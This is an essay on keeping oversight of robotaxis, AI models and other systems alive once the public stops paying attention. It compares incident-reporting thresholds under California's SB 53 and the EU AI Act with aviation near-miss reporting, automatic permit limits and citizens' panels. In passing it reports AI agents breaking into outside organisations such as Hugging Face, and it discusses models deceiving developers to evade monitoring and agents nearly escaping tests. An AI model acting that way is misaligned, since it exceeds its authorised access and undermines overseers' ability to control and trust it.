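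### Incident reports and their thresholds

A reporting duty requires a company to disclose faults, so the regulator doesn't have to rely on the public noticing them. In the robotaxi example, a company that reported every incident would alert the regulator after one month on average. But if only one incident in 20 were serious enough to require a report, the average would be 20 months, even if the company complied perfectly.

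Oversight under California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, depends heavily on the threshold for reporting. Developers of the most advanced AI models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours.

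When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a state official said the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the four kinds of incident the law covers require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires that a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Officials may be unable to tell whether an incident meets those conditions without the details that a report would give them.

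New York and Illinois use the same definition. Arnold and Llerena want companies to report surprising behaviour and security failures before anyone is hurt, and officials to have the power to investigate. The AI Incident Database shows that a wider definition is workable. It includes near harms, such as Uber's test cars running red lights, as Paeth, Atherton and colleagues note in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. They also warn that the same system can fail many people in much the same way, so a wider definition needs a method for grouping similar cases, or officials could receive more reports than they can handle.

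California's law is also hard to judge from outside. The state exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the emergency office's first anonymized summary is not due until 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. In August 2026 the legislator who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The following month a private watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

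The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI for some kinds of policing or hiring, must report theirs to national authorities.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews reporting, says the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had hacked outside organizations, after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. The office could therefore press them for information whether or not they were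 required to report to it.

It is still unclear which incidents companies must report to the AI Office. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI filed no formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law doesn't make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report.

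The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for most uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Formally, the delay covers the classification of these systems and their main safety duties, not the article on incident reports, but the reporting duty presumably has little effect until a system can legally count as high-risk. Familiar systems will face the new rules last. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the requirements will cover systems already on the market only if someone substantially modifies them later, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

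The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. This doesn't look like complacency, since legislators could hardly have relaxed because of experience with rules that had not yet started.

### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn those at other airlines.

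In 1976 the FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to collect such warnings. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which removes names before sharing what it learns, so they don't have to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports, most of them about events no passenger would have noticed.

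A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. It can't write rules or punish anyone, so it has little reason to defend the rules that were in force. It also keeps investigating after public interest has faded. It published its report on Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe 20 months after the crash. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and they criticized Uber for having no adequate way to deal with operators' complacency about automation.

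The NTSB doesn't need an airline's permission to examine how well its safeguards worked. Researchers from the AI research groups METR and Redwood Research had much less freedom when they examined the Hugging Face breach, which they could do only because OpenAI let them. According to Mission Local, OpenAI restricted them to events from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

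Aviation also shows that plentiful reports can fail to prevent an accident when the regulator doesn't act on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The FAA already had data showing a pattern of close calls near the airport but had not acted on it. When the NTSB reviewed that data after the collision, it found that between October 2021 and December 2024 helicopters and airliners had come within about a nautical mile of each other, with less than 400 feet of vertical separation, more than 15,000 times. In 85 of those cases they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

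Confidential reporting would transfer only partly to AI, because a pilot usually knows when she has nearly hit something, but an engineer may not know that an agent nearly escaped from a test. Staff could report the incidents they notice, but someone would have to search the records to find the rest. Companies may also avoid searching if each discovery brings bad publicity, so Arnold and Llerena suggest letting them submit some reports in anonymous or combined form.

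### Permits that shrink automatically

California lets driverless cars onto its roads in stages. A company tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to offer a public service. The state can also scale a service back. In August 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. But an official had to decide that the crash was serious enough to justify the request. An automatic rule would define which crashes require a cut before any company has passengers or profits to lose.

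Suppose a regulator halves a company's permitted fleet whenever it has too many injury crashes in 10 million miles. Waymo's record implies about seven over that distance. If crashes are independent, the chance of triggering the rule is as follows.

| Crashes that trigger the cut | If the cars are as safe as before | If their crash rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10% | 82% |
| 14 | 1% | 54% |

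The stricter rule catches more real deterioration but also punishes a safe company about one time in ten. A regulator could reduce the damage from false alarms by inspecting first and cutting the fleet only if the problem continued.

Since 2000 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has graded reactors on measures such as how often they shut down unexpectedly. A plant with more than three unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation loses its green rating and gets extra inspection, whether or not people nearby are worried.

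Such a rule can miss dangers because it responds only to what officials decided to measure. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining, while the plant's performance indicators were green. A rule based on robotaxi injuries would have missed the construction-zone incidents that led California to ban Waymo from freeways. Companies may also supply the data themselves, and Cruise left the most important part of its 2023 crash out of its reports.

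### Citizens' panels on a schedule

A panel of citizens drawn by lot can study a subject that most people have stopped thinking about. Its members don't need to be interested beforehand, because the organizers invite them, pay them and give them time to question experts.

The parliament of Belgium's small German-speaking community set up a permanent system of citizens' assemblies in 2019. A council of 24 citizens chooses subjects and calls assemblies of 25 to 50 people chosen by lot. The parliament has to debate the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any. A city could use the same arrangement to review its number-plate cameras every two years. That would give the cameras' users and critics a regular hearing even when there has been no scandal.

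But panels usually have no power of their own. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter". The government then dropped or weakened many of them, and in 2021 members rated its response 3.3 out of 10. Panels also depend on what officials show them. If a police force doesn't disclose misuse of its records, even a diligent panel of 50 citizens is unlikely to discover it in a few weekends.

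### Capture, waivers and budget cuts

As the public loses interest in a rule, the companies it regulates still have a reason to attend the meetings, so the rule may end up serving them. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the tech industry. SB 53 does not require the yearly outside audits that an earlier bill, vetoed by Newsom in 2024, would have required.

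Expertise is also scarce, so the same people move between AI companies and government. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, lists one author who has since joined Anthropic and another who now works at California's emergency office, which receives the incident reports. One of its advisers has moved to OpenAI. A regulator that hires from such a small group may come to share its assumptions, though these moves don't discredit the advice in the report.

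Defenders can reply that industry won these concessions while legislators and the press were following the bills closely, so public attention doesn't reliably prevent capture. Dividing oversight between agencies also helps. The NTSB can criticize the FAA because it doesn't write the FAA's rules, and a second agency may catch what the first missed, as in the Cruise case.

Officials can also keep a rule and stop applying it. In 1985, after hot gas damaged the shuttle's O-rings more severely than before, a NASA manager formally barred further launches until engineers had dealt with the problem. He then waived the restriction for every later flight, including Challenger's last. The best remedy is to publish each waiver with its reasons and an expiry date. This wouldn't stop a determined agency, but auditors and legislators could see the exceptions accumulate.

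Budget cuts can also weaken oversight while the law still requires inspections, and few people would notice. In the robotaxi example, stretching the interval between inspections from six months to three years raises the average delay to 18 + 0.25 × 36 = 27 months. Governments can protect funding for inspectors by charging the industry, as American nuclear regulation does. That makes it harder for a legislature to cut the agency's funding, but it also gives the agency a financial interest in the industry's survival. If the law set a minimum inspection frequency and automatically limited new permits when inspectors fell behind, companies would have a reason to want the inspectors funded.

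### Watching on the public's behalf

Oversight by experts is not the same as democratic control, even when the experts are honest and well funded. They can measure how often face recognition picks the wrong person, but that doesn't settle whether police should use it to enforce immigration rules. People who have stopped paying attention have not authorized experts to make that decision for them.

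The usual reply is that democracies already delegate most monitoring. Few voters read a government auditor's reports, yet auditors strengthen democratic control because elected representatives can act on their findings. On this argument, experts should look for faults and report them, while elected bodies decide which uses to allow and can dismiss the experts.

The reply is sound only if representatives and the public can see the results, and secrecy often prevents this. The court order that has kept Section 702 surveillance going since June is classified. California's emergency office may pass incident reports to the legislature but doesn't have to. CalMatters (2025) says the state's transparency measures stop short of full public visibility. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report could help hackers or expose a pilot who has admitted a mistake. But officials could still publish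 how many reports they received, what kinds of failure the reports described and how they responded. California's summary in January will be an early test of whether they do.

### What each view would choose

If familiarity erodes vigilance, oversight should rely on measures that work even after people stop sensing danger, such as inspections at fixed intervals, thresholds written before launch, and sunset clauses that actually end a power. Leaving near-miss reports to people who see them every day may be risky, because NASA's engineers studied the O-ring damage carefully and still came to accept it. Citizens' panels may also be unreliable, because their members share the public's lowered expectations. A panel could partly correct for this by starting with a record of what officials promised when the system was new.

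Staged permits suit the learning view because they let a company expand as evidence of safety builds up. They require honest incident reports and figures for miles driven, or officials can't tell whether a good record comes from experience or luck. Supporters of this view would dislike a deadline that took a safe service off the road because legislators were too busy to act. But they could favor sunset clauses on the restrictions instead, so that regulators had to justify keeping them.

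Supporters of the alarm view should favor spending on whatever makes failures public: low reporting thresholds, protection for employees who speak up, and investigators who can demand records. Officials also need the power to stop a system quickly, as California did on its freeways. Supporters could reasonably skip frequent inspections for visible problems such as blocked streets, but they would also need inspections to catch hidden failures in police databases and AI agents.
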